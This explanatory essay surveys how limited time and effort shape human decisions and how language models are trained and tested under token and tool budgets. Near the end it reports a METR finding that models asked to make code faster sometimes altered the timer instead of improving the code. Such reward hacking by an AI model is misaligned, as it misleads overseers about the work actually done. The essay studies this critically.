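| 2.5 seconds | 1.0 | 65% | 88% |
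| 5 seconds | 1.5 | 83% | 95% |

Someone with no habits would guess at random when hurried, while someone with a bad habit would do worse than chance. The version of the model with a prior fitted the participants' choices better, with an average error of 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for the version without one.

The good fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the model had a separate adjustable utility for each answer to each puzzle, and Ortega and Stocker calculated the prior from the same test choices that the model was then used to explain. Measuring people's habits during practice and using them to predict the later answers would have been a harder test. Still, people gave the most common solution slightly more often than it was correct, as they would if they had learned a habit.

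A fifth puzzle, which nobody had practised, appeared once in each block of test trials. For this puzzle, the fitted utilities were fairly flat, so people had no strong preference for the right answer. Much of their success with the other four may therefore have come from recognising a familiar puzzle instead of solving it each time, though one unfamiliar puzzle isn't enough to be sure. Such recognition would be a human version of AERA's self-compilation.

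In the theory, people neither know nor control β. People who fall back on habit when time is short may be using their time well, but this experiment gives no evidence that they want to save time.

### How rewards set the pace

In 2007, Yael Niv and colleagues proposed that an animal's average reward rate determines how fast it should act. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* explains that acting faster takes more effort but brings all later rewards sooner. An animal that earns an average of R units of reward per second gives up R·τ units by spending τ seconds on an action.

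Suppose the effort of acting in τ seconds is 16/τ, in the same units as the reward. The total cost is then

16/τ + R·τ

and it is lowest when τ = 4/√R. An animal that earns 1 unit per second should take 4 seconds, and one that earns 4 units per second should take 2. The exact relation depends on how steeply effort rises with speed, but a richer environment always calls for faster action. Like the delivery robot, the animal needs no separate drive to hurry.

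Unlike running or pressing a lever faster, thinking more carefully takes more time as well as more effort, so an animal that earns a lot per second has a reason to move faster but think less. Otto and Daw (2017), in *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, used the theory to predict when people will make a mental effort. They found that effort varied with the value of time, and that the size of this effect depended on how good a person's cognitive control was. Cognitive control is the ability to override an automatic response, for example to name the colour of a word's ink instead of reading the word.

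Lin, Ristic and colleagues (2022) write in *The Average Reward Rate Modulates Behavioral and Neural Indices of Effortful Control* that people make more errors in such tasks when the average reward rate is high, "presumably" because they withdraw effort. This explanation is uncertain because people could also make more errors by answering sooner while concentrating just as hard.

A larger reward also makes both time and a correct answer more valuable. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, people worked at their own pace, earning money for correct answers and losing it for errors. Larger rewards made them faster without making them less accurate, while larger penalties made them slower and more accurate. The experimenters could explain both results by assuming that people maximise reward per second, minus a cost for mental effort. Under this assumption,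 people can speed up without making more errors if they can pay closer attention.

Time and energy can also have separate effects. *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making* compared ordinary movements with ones that took either more effort or more time. Extra effort lowered the average reward rate by about 5%, and extra time by about 15%. The slower movements reduced the reward rate of all 31 participants, while the harder ones clearly reduced it for only 20. Some people responded to the slower movements by deciding more quickly.

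Speeding up to make up for lost time is the opposite of what the delivery robot should do. If each trip takes 10 seconds instead of 5, the robot should plan for 11.5 seconds instead of 8.6, because it now earns less per second and so gives up less by planning for another second. People who sped up their decisions may have been too slow before, or they may have wanted each trial to last about as long as usual, in which case they were saving time without getting more reward for it.

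Animals also depart from the theory in simple choices. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* (Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler, 2014) reviews experiments in which an animal chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Suppose the choice is between 2 pellets after 2 seconds and 4 pellets after 6 seconds, and each trial lasts 10 seconds whatever the animal chooses. The large reward brings in twice as much food per trial, but in experiments with this design animals don't always choose it. Some biologists therefore proposed that animals maximise the food they get per second of waiting within a single trial. By that measure, the small reward earns 1 pellet per second and the large one 0.67. This rule fits the choices better, although an animal that follows it gets less food in the long run.

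Adjusting effort may itself take effort. *The Cost of Regulating Effort* (Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which signals indicated the size of the next reward or the difficulty of the task. People used a signal when it applied to the next six trials, but not when it applied only to the next one. To use invented numbers, if an adjustment takes effort equivalent to 3 points and gains 1 point per trial, it results in a net loss of 2 points over one trial and a net gain of 3 over six. This is a mild form of the regress of deciding how to decide, and people seem to deal with it by adjusting their effort only occasionally. The result also makes the simplest version of the theory less plausible, since that version assumes that changing effort from moment to moment takes no effort.

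### Fatigue, boredom and the wish to learn

One explanation of mental fatigue is that thinking uses up some physical resource, so tired people have less of it left. Embrey, Mason and colleagues, in *The effect of opportunity costs on cognitive effort*, describe an alternative, in which the feeling of effort is a useful signal. Someone marking essays can't use the same mental processes for much else at the same time. The longer she spends on an unrewarding task, the more she gives up by not doing other things, and the unpleasant feeling pushes her towards something better.

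In 2022, Agrawal and colleagues used this idea to distinguish fatigue from boredom. On their account, fatigue signals the value of offline processing (mental work that improves later decisions without new input), while boredom signals the value of exploring. Both rest and exploration give up some reward now for better performance later, as the delivery robot did when it spent a minute practising.

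This is similar to Steunebrink and colleagues' schedule of Work, Play and Dream. But designers wrote that schedule for the machine, while in Agrawal and colleagues' account people rely on a feeling to know when to switch.

The two explanations of fatigue make different predictions about what happens when a more attractive task suddenly becomes available. If fatigue reflects what else a person could be doing, her current task should become more tiring, even if the work itself stays the same. If fatigue comes from a shortage of some resource, the new alternative shouldn't make any difference. Higher pay is a less useful test because either explanation could account for a tired person working harder in response. The task might now be worth more to her than the alternatives, or the pay might persuade her to use up a reserve she had been keeping.

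Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer (2016), in *Motivated cognition*, propose that curiosity consists of several mechanisms. The simplest respond to anything new or surprising, others reward the reduction of uncertainty, and the most complex involve monitoring one's own thinking. They suggest that these mechanisms evolved because they steer an animal towards the activities where it learns fastest, and away from those that are random or too familiar. This is close to Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress, and it would keep people from getting stuck watching the noisy television.

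Gottlieb and colleagues drew this theory from earlier findings in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning. It is hard to test by watching what people choose. Someone who prefers moderately difficult puzzles may choose them because she is making progress, or because she likes being right about two thirds of the time. To separate these explanations, an experimenter can include a task that gives a moderate success rate but can't be learned, such as predicting a biased coin. A person motivated by progress should lose interest in the coin, while one who likes moderate success should keep playing.

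Inzlicht and colleagues argued in 2018 that people sometimes value effort for its own sake, although they also avoid it. People climb mountains that they could go up by cable car, and buy crosswords when they could read the answers. Effort may have become rewarding because it has often come before a reward, which would make it a secondary reward in Barto and colleagues' sense. A theory in which people always try to save effort can't be right, because the same person may want to get through her emails as fast as possible and then spend two hours on a crossword.

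### Resource rationality and its costs

Psychologists who apply bounded optimality to the human mind call their approach *resource rationality*. Falk Lieder, who developed it with Tom Griffiths, summarises the results in his *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*. Of the strategies a particular brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest expected value after subtracting the expected value of the time and mental resources it uses.

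Lieder applies this to *anchoring*, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Suppose someone would estimate a building's height at 100 metres if she had enough time to think, but she has just seen the number 40. She starts at 40 and adjusts upwards, closing 20% of the remaining gap each time. If she loses 1 point for each metre of error and 3 points for each adjustment, she should stop after seven adjustments, at 87 metres. If she loses 6 points for each adjustment, she should stop after four, at 75 metres. Had she started at 160, she would have stopped at 113 or 125 metres. Her estimates stay biased towards the starting number because another adjustment would lose her more points than it saved. (The numbers are invented, and the adjustments in Lieder's model are partly random.)

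The theory predicts that the bias grows when the penalty for taking longer increases and shrinks when the penalty for errors increases. Lieder and his colleagues confirmed both predictions in two experiments.

He explains people's exaggerated fear of rare disasters in a similar way. Someone who can imagine only a few outcomes before deciding should imagine each one with a frequency proportional to

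probability × distance of its value from the average

Suppose an investment gains 10 points with a probability of 99% and loses 1,000 points with a probability of 1%, and the average of past experience is 0. Each outcome is weighted by its probability times its distance from that average. The weights are 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 for the gain and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the loss, so the investor should imagine the loss about half of the time. She should then correct for having imagined it so often, but she can't correct completely if she imagines only a few outcomes. In an experiment, people overestimated the frequency of events more when they judged the events to be more extreme, as this account predicts.

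According to Lieder, people learn from experience to predict how much reward each strategy will bring and how long it will take, then choose the one with the highest expected reward after subtracting the value of the time. In his experiments, people who began by thinking too little learned to think more, and those who began by thinking too much learned to think less. This is some of the clearest evidence that a limited agent can learn to use its time better without a designer setting the rule. However, these people learned how long to think, which is different from acquiring a drive to be fast.

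An obvious objection is that a researcher who can choose the costs can make any behaviour look rational. In the first example of the stopping rule, where the gain from thinking after t seconds was 10·exp(−t/10) points per second, every possible stopping time is the best one for some cost of time. Stopping after 10 seconds is best if each second costs 3.7 points, and stopping after 20 is best if each second costs 1.4.

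Lieder's method gives this objection some support. A researcher states the problem the mind has to solve, assumes a set of strategies and their costs, finds the best strategy and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher may revise the assumptions and try again. Similarly, when animals failed to maximise the long-term reward rate, biologists replaced it with the rate in a single trial.

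A researcher can test an estimated cost of thinking by checking whether it explains more than one choice. If thinking costs the person who stopped after 10 seconds 3.7 points per second, she should think for 16.9 seconds when the same problem has twice as much at stake. If she stops after 10 again, either the estimate or the theory is wrong. A researcher can also measure the cost in a separate task. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* notes that people widely agree that mental effort is unpleasant but that very little work has measured how unpleasant it is, and suggests measuring the reward people give up to avoid it. If someone is equally willing to do a hard task for $1.40 or an easy one for $1, the extra effort costs her 40 cents. The researcher can then use this figure to predict her choices in other tasks.

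Experimenters can also set part of the cost, as Hausfeld and Resnjanskij did by reducing payoffs over time. The anchoring experiments also varied cost. They are good evidence against the claim that the theory fits any result, because the bias could have stayed the same or moved in the opposite direction. But a direction is easier to predict than an amount, and other theories would also predict that people are less careful when they hurry.

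People sometimes decide less well than the theory predicts. Lieder and his colleagues used a computer to search for the best strategies in several kinds of bet. For bets with low stakes and one very probable outcome, the search found that the best strategy was to check only the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet whose payoff reached a threshold. When checking a payoff cost the equivalent of 1 cent and the largest payoff was 25 cents, the best threshold was about 16 cents. Simon had left open where a satisficer's aspiration level should come from, and here it depends on the cost of checking. People used this strategy very often where it was the best one, but overall their decisions were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. Lieder allows researchers to stop revising the theory if their assumptions about the mind's limits are realistic, even if such a gap remains.

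The objection doesn't mention that if people sometimes value effort, a cost measured in one task may not apply in another. The person who needed an extra 40 cents to do a dull memory test might pay to do an equally hard puzzle. A researcher can explain this by giving each task its own cost, but then can't use those costs to predict what people will do in a new task.

### From people to machines

These experiments show that people with limited time can adjust how they think, and that they can learn to do it better. They are much weaker evidence that limits make people curious or make them want to be fast or save effort. Most participants had a reason to hurry because the experimenters gave them a deadline or took money away. Their curiosity, boredom and dislike of effort already existed before the experiments began.

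A machine with equally tight limits need not have any of these feelings. It can run the same calculation all night without becoming bored, unless someone has built in a signal that works like boredom. An operator can also often give a program more processors, whereas a person can't add a second brain, so a shortcut that is rational for a person may be a bad one for a machine.

Human experiments can't separate the effect of having limits from the effect of having evolved. Sorg and colleagues could let their simulated bird plan further ahead until the added reward stopped helping. Psychologists can temporarily tighten a person's limits with a deadline or a distracting second task, but they have no person without limits for comparison.

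## Language models trained and tested under time and token budgets

Researchers can give the same language model 500 words of thinking on one run and 50,000 on the next, whereas they can't temporarily remove a person's limits. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. A *reasoning model* writes out its working before it answers, and developers train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. This reward usually ignores length, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000 (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026). When Arora and Zanette asked a reasoning model what 1 + 1 is, it wrote more than a page before answering (*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, 2025).

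Tokens are a convenient measure of time because a model takes about the same time to write each one. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, timed two DeepSeek models at 0.047 seconds per token, so 8,000 tokens took about six minutes. But unlike the external clock that AERA used, a token count doesn't reflect the extra time that a slower computer takes.

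### Stopping a model in mid-thought

Like an anytime algorithm, a language model's written reasoning usually gives better results the longer it runs, with diminishing returns. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) found that accuracy on maths problems rose by about the same amount each time their model's reasoning doubled in length, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens helped about as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000.

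Reasoning models differ from anytime algorithms when they are interrupted. Once anytime weighted A\* has found its first route, it can return a complete route whenever it is stopped, but a model's unfinished reasoning may contain no answer. Wen and colleagues saw this when they had DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, play simple games with a limit on its thinking. When the limit cut R1 off, it usually produced no move. It scored 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while DeepSeek V3, which doesn't write long reasoning, scored 0.39.

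One remedy, used by Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, is to stop the model's thinking at a token limit, add an ellipsis and a marker that ends the thinking, and prompt the model for a final answer of at most 128 tokens. Before any further training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 45.6% of their maths problems correctly with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and an average of 39.8% across 32 limits spaced 250 tokens apart. So unfinished reasoning often contains enough for an answer, even if the model hasn't yet written one.

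How useful an early answer is depends on the task. A maths answer is right or wrong, but a half-finished travel plan may already include a good hotel and lack only the trains. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, give trip planning as an example of a task where partial solutions are useful, and propose an "Anytime Index" that measures how well solution quality improves as the model writes more.

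A reasoning model also lacks a reliable measure of its own progress. Anytime weighted A\* can calculate an upper limit on how much slower its route is than the best one, but a model that has just solved an equation has no such limit and must judge whether another check is worth the tokens. The training methods below are meant to improve that judgement.

### A penalty on length

Arora and Zanette's method generates several answers to each question and gives every correct one the reward

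1 − α·σ((length − average length) / standard deviation)

A wrong answer earns 0. The average and standard deviation come from the lengths of the correct answers to the same question. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α, also between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty. If correct answers average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 500, and α is 0.2, then a correct answer of 1,500 tokens earns 0.95, one of 2,000 tokens earns 0.90 and one of 2,500 tokens earns 0.85.

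A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, however long the correct answer is. Arora and Zanette use this to prove that the penalty doesn't lower the accuracy of an ideal model, which can learn any way of answering and has at least one correct answer available for every question. But a real model doesn't know in advance which answers will be correct. Suppose a quick answer of 1,500 tokens is right 90% of the time and a careful one of 2,500 tokens is right 95% of the time. With α at 0.2, the quick answer earns 0.85 on average and the careful one 0.81, so training favours the quick one. With α at 0.05, training favours the careful one, which earns 0.92 on average compared with 0.89 for the quick one.

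The penalty also differs from the stopping rule's fixed cost of time because it varies by question. With the figures above, 100 extra tokens lower the reward by about 0.01. On a harder question, where the standard deviation might be 4,000, they lower it by about 0.001, even though the user waits just as long for them. Arora and Zanette chose this scaling so that the penalty wouldn't fall too heavily on hard problems.

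Two small models were trained on 3,200 problems and tested on maths problems of varying difficulty. The table gives results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters. MATH is a standard set of problems, and AIME is a competition for strong secondary-school students.

| Test | α | Average tokens before | Average tokens after | Accuracy lost | Points lost per 1,000 tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
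| MATH | 0.1 | 4,000 | 2,800 | 1 point | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.2 | 14,000 | 9,000 | 2 points | 0.4 |

Arora and Zanette describe the saving on AIME as 30%, though these lengths give about 36%. The test has only 30 questions and the model answered each ten times, so a difference of 2 percentage points is six answers out of 300 and could be due to chance. On primary-school problems, the model used about half as many tokens with similar accuracy.

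The penalty doesn't explain all of this reduction, because answers to MATH and AIME also got shorter when α was zero. Arora and Zanette suggest this happened because the models had never had reinforcement learning before, or because the training problems were too easy. It is therefore fairer to compare against a model that had the same training without the penalty. The model trained with an α of 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens than that one on primary-school problems and 22% fewer on AIME, so it had learned to shorten its reasoning mostly on problems that needed less of it.

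A small technical choice can make the penalty much stronger than the designer intended. Many training methods divide differences in reward by their standard deviation. If all the answers to a question are correct and their rewards are spread evenly from 1 − α to 1, the shortest answer gets a score of

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3

The α cancels out, so a tiny penalty pushes the model towards short answers as strongly as a large one does. When Arora and Zanette trained a model this way, its answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy fell sharply.

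Penalising wrong answers for their length may also teach a model to give up, because if it fails every attempt at a hard question, the shortest failure earns the highest reward. This could be why earlier researchers found training more stable when they penalised only correct answers for length, a result that *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* describes as unexplained. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists other precautions, such as limiting the reward for brevity to prevent a "length collapse" early in training, or adjusting the penalty to the model's current accuracy.

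Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that the design of the penalty matters less than the rest of the training. Their penalty cuts answers off at a limit. After improving how the training handled rewards and chose examples, they reduced output by more than 70% and still beat the accuracy of the earlier methods they compared. If they are right, the losses in the table reflect one training procedure as much as how much thinking the problems need.

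### Obeying a stated length

Aggarwal and Welleck let the user choose the length. They add an instruction to each problem, such as "Think for 2,000 tokens", and train the model with the reward

1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.0003 × (tokens above or below the target)

They call the result L1-Exact. It resembles a contract algorithm, since it learns its allowance before it starts. They then trained it further to treat the number as a maximum. This version, L1-Max, earns nothing for a wrong answer, and for a correct one it earns

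0.5 + 0.0003 × (target − tokens used)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. (Aggarwal and Welleck give the figure 0.0003 only for the exact version, so its use here is an assumption.) The table compares the two rewards when the target is 2,000 tokens.

| Answer | Reward for L1-Exact | Reward for L1-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 |
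| Correct, 2,300 tokens | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

L1-Exact's reward gives it no incentive to use fewer tokens than instructed. If it solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and the target was 2,000, it scores higher by writing another 1,000. A correct 500-token answer scores −0.05 when the target was 4,000, which is worse than a wrong answer of the right length. L1-Max, by contrast, scores higher by finishing early.

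On maths problems, L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than a version of the same model trained without a length target, while L1-Max matched that version. L1-Max often needed half as many tokens as L1-Exact. Saving tokens therefore had little effect on accuracy at generous lengths, but reduced it at short ones. L1-Max solved 48.5% of the problems when its answers averaged 866 tokens and 46.2% when they averaged 720. That is a loss of about 16 percentage points per 1,000 tokens saved, roughly 20 times the rate for Arora and Zanette's larger model on MATH. The models and problems differ, but diminishing returns would produce a gap like this.

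With limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 also scored 20 to 25 points higher than *budget forcing*, which cuts off a model's reasoning at the limit and makes it answer, or adds the word "Wait" if the model stops too early. Being given the limit in advance helps a model for the same reason that it helped weighted A\* choose its weight.

Aggarwal and Welleck report that the average length of L1-Exact's answers was only about 3% off target on maths problems. But answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short in this average. The root-mean-square error, which prevents this cancelling, was 18%, and longer training reduced it to 10%. On other kinds of questions, even the average length was off by 20 to 40%. Errors of this size would be acceptable for controlling a monthly bill, but not for a robot that has to act before a door closes.

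### Being ready at any time

Someone who uses L1 has to know the right allowance. Qi and colleagues instead train a model for an uncertain deadline. Their system, AnytimeReasoner, takes one long piece of reasoning, cuts it at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and asks for an answer at each cut. The reward is

P₁·r₁ + P₂·r₂ + P₃·r₃ + P₄·r₄

where P is the probability of each limit and r is the share of correct answers at that cut. If the limits are equally likely and the model works out the answer after 3,000 tokens, it is ready at three of the four cuts and earns 0.75. If it needs 7,000 tokens, it earns 0.25. Ordinary training would give both a reward of 1. AnytimeReasoner therefore favours fast reasoning without charging anything for tokens.

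Qi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 maths problems and compared it with the same model trained by a standard method that rewards only the final answer.

| Training | Average accuracy over 32 limits | Accuracy with 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Standard | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, final answer only | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, four equally likely limits | 46.0% | 52.5% |

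The full system gained 3.0 points on average and 1.8 points at the highest limit over standard training, without a larger allowance at any limit. Qi and colleagues' other improvements, shown in the third row, account for 1.9 of the 3.0 points. They train the model separately to summarise unfinished reasoning and reduce the noise in the training signal. The random limits added the other 1.1 points but lowered accuracy at the highest limit by a negligible 0.2.

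In a separate comparison, the reward for early answers also shortened the model's reasoning, although a model that had found the answer lost no reward by continuing to reason. Qi and colleagues report that two length penalties also shortened the reasoning, but with lower accuracy and less stable training. They appear to have tried only one strength of each penalty, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach is better.

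An interruptible model suits a busy service. If too many requests arrive at once, the operator can stop some early and still return reasonable answers, and can allow more time when demand falls. With a length penalty, the operator would have to set the level of brevity during training.

### Games that don't wait

In all these experiments, the maths problem stays the same while the model thinks. Wen and colleagues built three games that keep changing during that time. The model has to cross a road with moving cars, steer a snake towards food that soon disappears, or cook with a partner who doesn't wait. Each game advances whenever the model has written a fixed number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

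A planning agent that used R1 to think for as long as it needed scored 0.92 when the game advanced every 32,000 tokens, but 0.05 when the game advanced every 4,000. At the faster pace, the cars in the game had moved by the time the agent had a plan. The faster pace didn't lower the score of a reactive agent, which had to choose a move at every step, but its score dropped from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

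Wen and colleagues' own system, AgileThinker, runs two models at once. One plans without interruption, and the other reads the unfinished plan shortly before each deadline and chooses a move for the current situation. This avoids the problem of stopping a model halfway, because reasoning that has not reached an answer may still contain a useful warning, such as that the nearest apple leads into a trap. AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 as the pressure increased.

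They repeated the test with a real clock, advancing the games every six minutes.

| Game | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

AgileThinker runs two models in parallel, so it writes more text in the same six minutes than a single model does, and the scores don't show this advantage. The games are also extremely slow by human standards. At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, even their highest time pressure left about three minutes for each move.

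In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to handle time pressure on its own. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on a road-crossing game and a version of Snake that advanced every 50 to 400 tokens. During training, the game continued while the model reasoned, and new observations appeared in its reasoning as soon as the game changed, so it could abandon a move that had become dangerous. Training began with 1,600 tokens between updates and gradually reduced this number.

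The table shows how often each agent won a road-crossing task in which it had to reach the far side and come back. None of the agents had trained on this task.

| Tokens between updates | Trained in a game that waits | Forced to move at every update | Schneider and colleagues' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
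| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The agents lost for different reasons. The one trained in a game that waited for its moves never made a bad move, but cars hit it while it was thinking. The one that had to move at every update stepped in front of cars because it hadn't had enough time to think. At the highest pressure, Schneider and colleagues' agent lost 19.0% of its games by waiting too long and 11.7% by moving badly.

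They also added the parts of their training one at a time in Snake. With 50 tokens between updates, training in real time raised the reward from 0.02 to 0.55 on familiar tasks. Showing the model new observations while it reasoned raised the reward to 0.60, and gradually increasing the time pressure raised it to 0.85. On an unfamiliar task, that last step raised the reward only from 0.57 to 0.60, so the gradual schedule may have taught the model about the particular tasks as well as how to act quickly.

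The agent's reward depended only on the game, with no penalty for tokens. Thinking longer hurt the agent only because the cars kept moving, much as it hurt the delivery robot only because it was missing deliveries. The result supports the idea that a limited agent can come to hurry because hurrying serves its goal, and supports it more strongly than the results from length penalties do. The evidence would be stronger still if a single trained agent thought briefly in fast games and at length in slow ones. But the training schedule ended at the speed chosen for the run, which suggests that Schneider and colleagues trained a separate agent for each speed. They acknowledge that they tested only one small model in simple games, and that a designer can't slow down the physical world for early training.

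### Stopping with most of the budget left

Agents that use tools also have to budget their tool calls. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. The agents hardly used a larger allowance of searches, although the researchers had expected it to help. An agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, allowed 100 searches, made about 14 and then stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

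The researchers then gave the agent a short notice after every search with the number of searches and page visits it had used and had left. They also gave it brief advice on how to behave with a large or small budget.

| Agent | Searches allowed | Searches made | Correct answers | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the notice | 10 | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Without the notice | 100 | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
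| With the notice | 10 | 8.5 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

With 10 searches allowed, the agent given the notice did about as well as an agent without it that was allowed 100, for 31% less money. It cost 31% more than an agent without the notice that was also allowed 10, and answered 2.5 percentage points more of the questions correctly. So the notice led the agent to use more of its allowance, and to use it better, rather than to save money. With 100 searches allowed, the notice raised accuracy to 14.6%.

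The results varied by about a point between runs, so any single comparison is uncertain. But the notice raised scores by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of search questions. The agents received advice along with the budget numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing the budget.

These agents stopped too early, while the model that wrote a page about 1 + 1 went on too long. Neither a general drive to save effort nor a general habit of using everything available explains both mistakes. The models learned how long to continue from training that gave them little reason to match their effort to a budget. They date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger models may be better at judging when to stop.

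Liu and colleagues then built an agent that plans around its budget. It keeps a checklist of finished and failed steps so that it doesn't repeat a search. When it has an answer, it checks each part of the question and decides whether to continue, try something else or finish. *Anytime Verified Agents* divides a budget chosen by the user among searching for a solution, generating several answers and checking them. It decides where to search further by estimating the value of information, which applies a version of Russell and Wefald's theory to language models. In both systems, the designers wrote the procedure for managing the budget.

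### Saving effort now or later

A model trained with a length penalty has something like an intrinsic motive to be brief, because training rewarded it for each token it saved, whether or not anybody was waiting. One can test for this motive by removing other reasons to be brief, telling the model that it has unlimited time and tokens. Arora and Zanette's reward would not teach a model to respond to this, because the penalty stayed the same throughout training. L1 does respond to a stated allowance, but it learned to follow an instruction about length and didn't have to work out what its time was worth.

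Steunebrink and colleagues envision a machine that, besides keeping its answers short, would spend time now to become faster later. Suppose an agent has to clean up a series of similar spreadsheets (the numbers here are invented). Cleaning one by hand takes 3,000 tokens. Writing a program to do it would take 8,000 tokens, and using the program would then take 500 tokens per spreadsheet.

| Number of spreadsheets | By hand | With the program |
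|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 tokens | 8,500 tokens |
| 3 | 9,000 tokens | 9,500 tokens |
| 4 | 12,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| 20 | 60,000 tokens | 18,000 tokens |

With four or more spreadsheets, the agent should write the program. But a length penalty applied to each answer separately would discourage this, since the first answer would be by far the longest and the program would shorten only the later ones. If the program were deleted after each training problem, it wouldn't shorten later answers either. A length penalty can therefore train a model to be brief but also discourage it from doing extra work now that would shorten later answers.

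Wen and colleagues tested something close to such an investment. In one version of their planning agent, R1 wrote a program that chose the moves, so that it no longer had to reason about each one. This resembles AERA's self-compilation, except that R1 wrote the program before practising the skill. The program helped in the road-crossing game, which has a simple solution. In Snake and the cooking game, it did worse than letting R1 choose moves directly, because good play depended on too many details of the situation. The experimenters had told R1 to write the program, so they tested whether the investment was worthwhile but not whether R1 would have chosen it.

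Liu and colleagues also built a small investment into their agent's procedure for each question. When the agent decides to continue or change direction, it writes a short summary of what it has found, which replaces the full record. Writing the summary takes tokens, but the agent then has less to read at every later step.

A better test of motive would give an agent one budget for a whole series of tasks and let it keep any tools it made. Experimenters would tell some agents that three spreadsheets remained and others that twenty remained. An agent with an instrumental motive to be efficient should write a reusable program only in the longer series. In another condition, experimenters would warn the agent that its files will be deleted after each task. If it still wrote the program, it would probably be following a habit from its training.

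Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that an operating system limits a program's resources from outside, without representing what the program is for or whether letting it continue is worth the resources. Foster lists runaway resource use among the recurring failures of agents in practice. A fixed limit will eventually stop such an agent, but it gives the agent no reason to stop sooner, once the work is no longer worth doing.

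### What a clock or a token count can miss

An agent can get a good score for speed by making real improvements or by falsifying the measurement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that models it had asked to make code faster sometimes did the latter. In a hypothetical case, a model could replace a program that runs for 10 seconds with one that runs for 4, or change the timer to report 0.1 seconds. If the reward depends only on the timer, changing the timer gets a higher reward for less work.

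The same problem can arise with tokens, because a model can move its work to where the limit doesn't apply. Qi and colleagues limit the model's thinking tokens, so a model could gain by doing its calculations in the final answer, but they also limit that answer to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for this. An agent with a limit only on searches could compensate for having fewer searches by reasoning at great length. Liu and colleagues therefore report the total cost of tokens and tool calls in money. An external clock like AERA's would also help, provided the agent can't reach it.

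Shorter reasoning can also be harder for a reader to follow. The rewards described above depend on correct answers and token counts, not on whether a person can understand the reasoning, so a sentence that explains a step to a reader but doesn't help the model find the answer lowers the score. Arora and Zanette accordingly present their method as suitable when the user doesn't need the reasoning as part of the answer.

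Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in outputs of 512, even after adjusting for length. Words associated with drawing conclusions were two to ten times as frequent. In its shortest outputs, the model often gave only the final answer after its reasoning. Word frequencies measure readability only indirectly, and a short argument can be easier to follow than a long one. A more direct experiment would plant mistakes in a model's reasoning before and after training with a length penalty, and measure how often and how quickly people find them.
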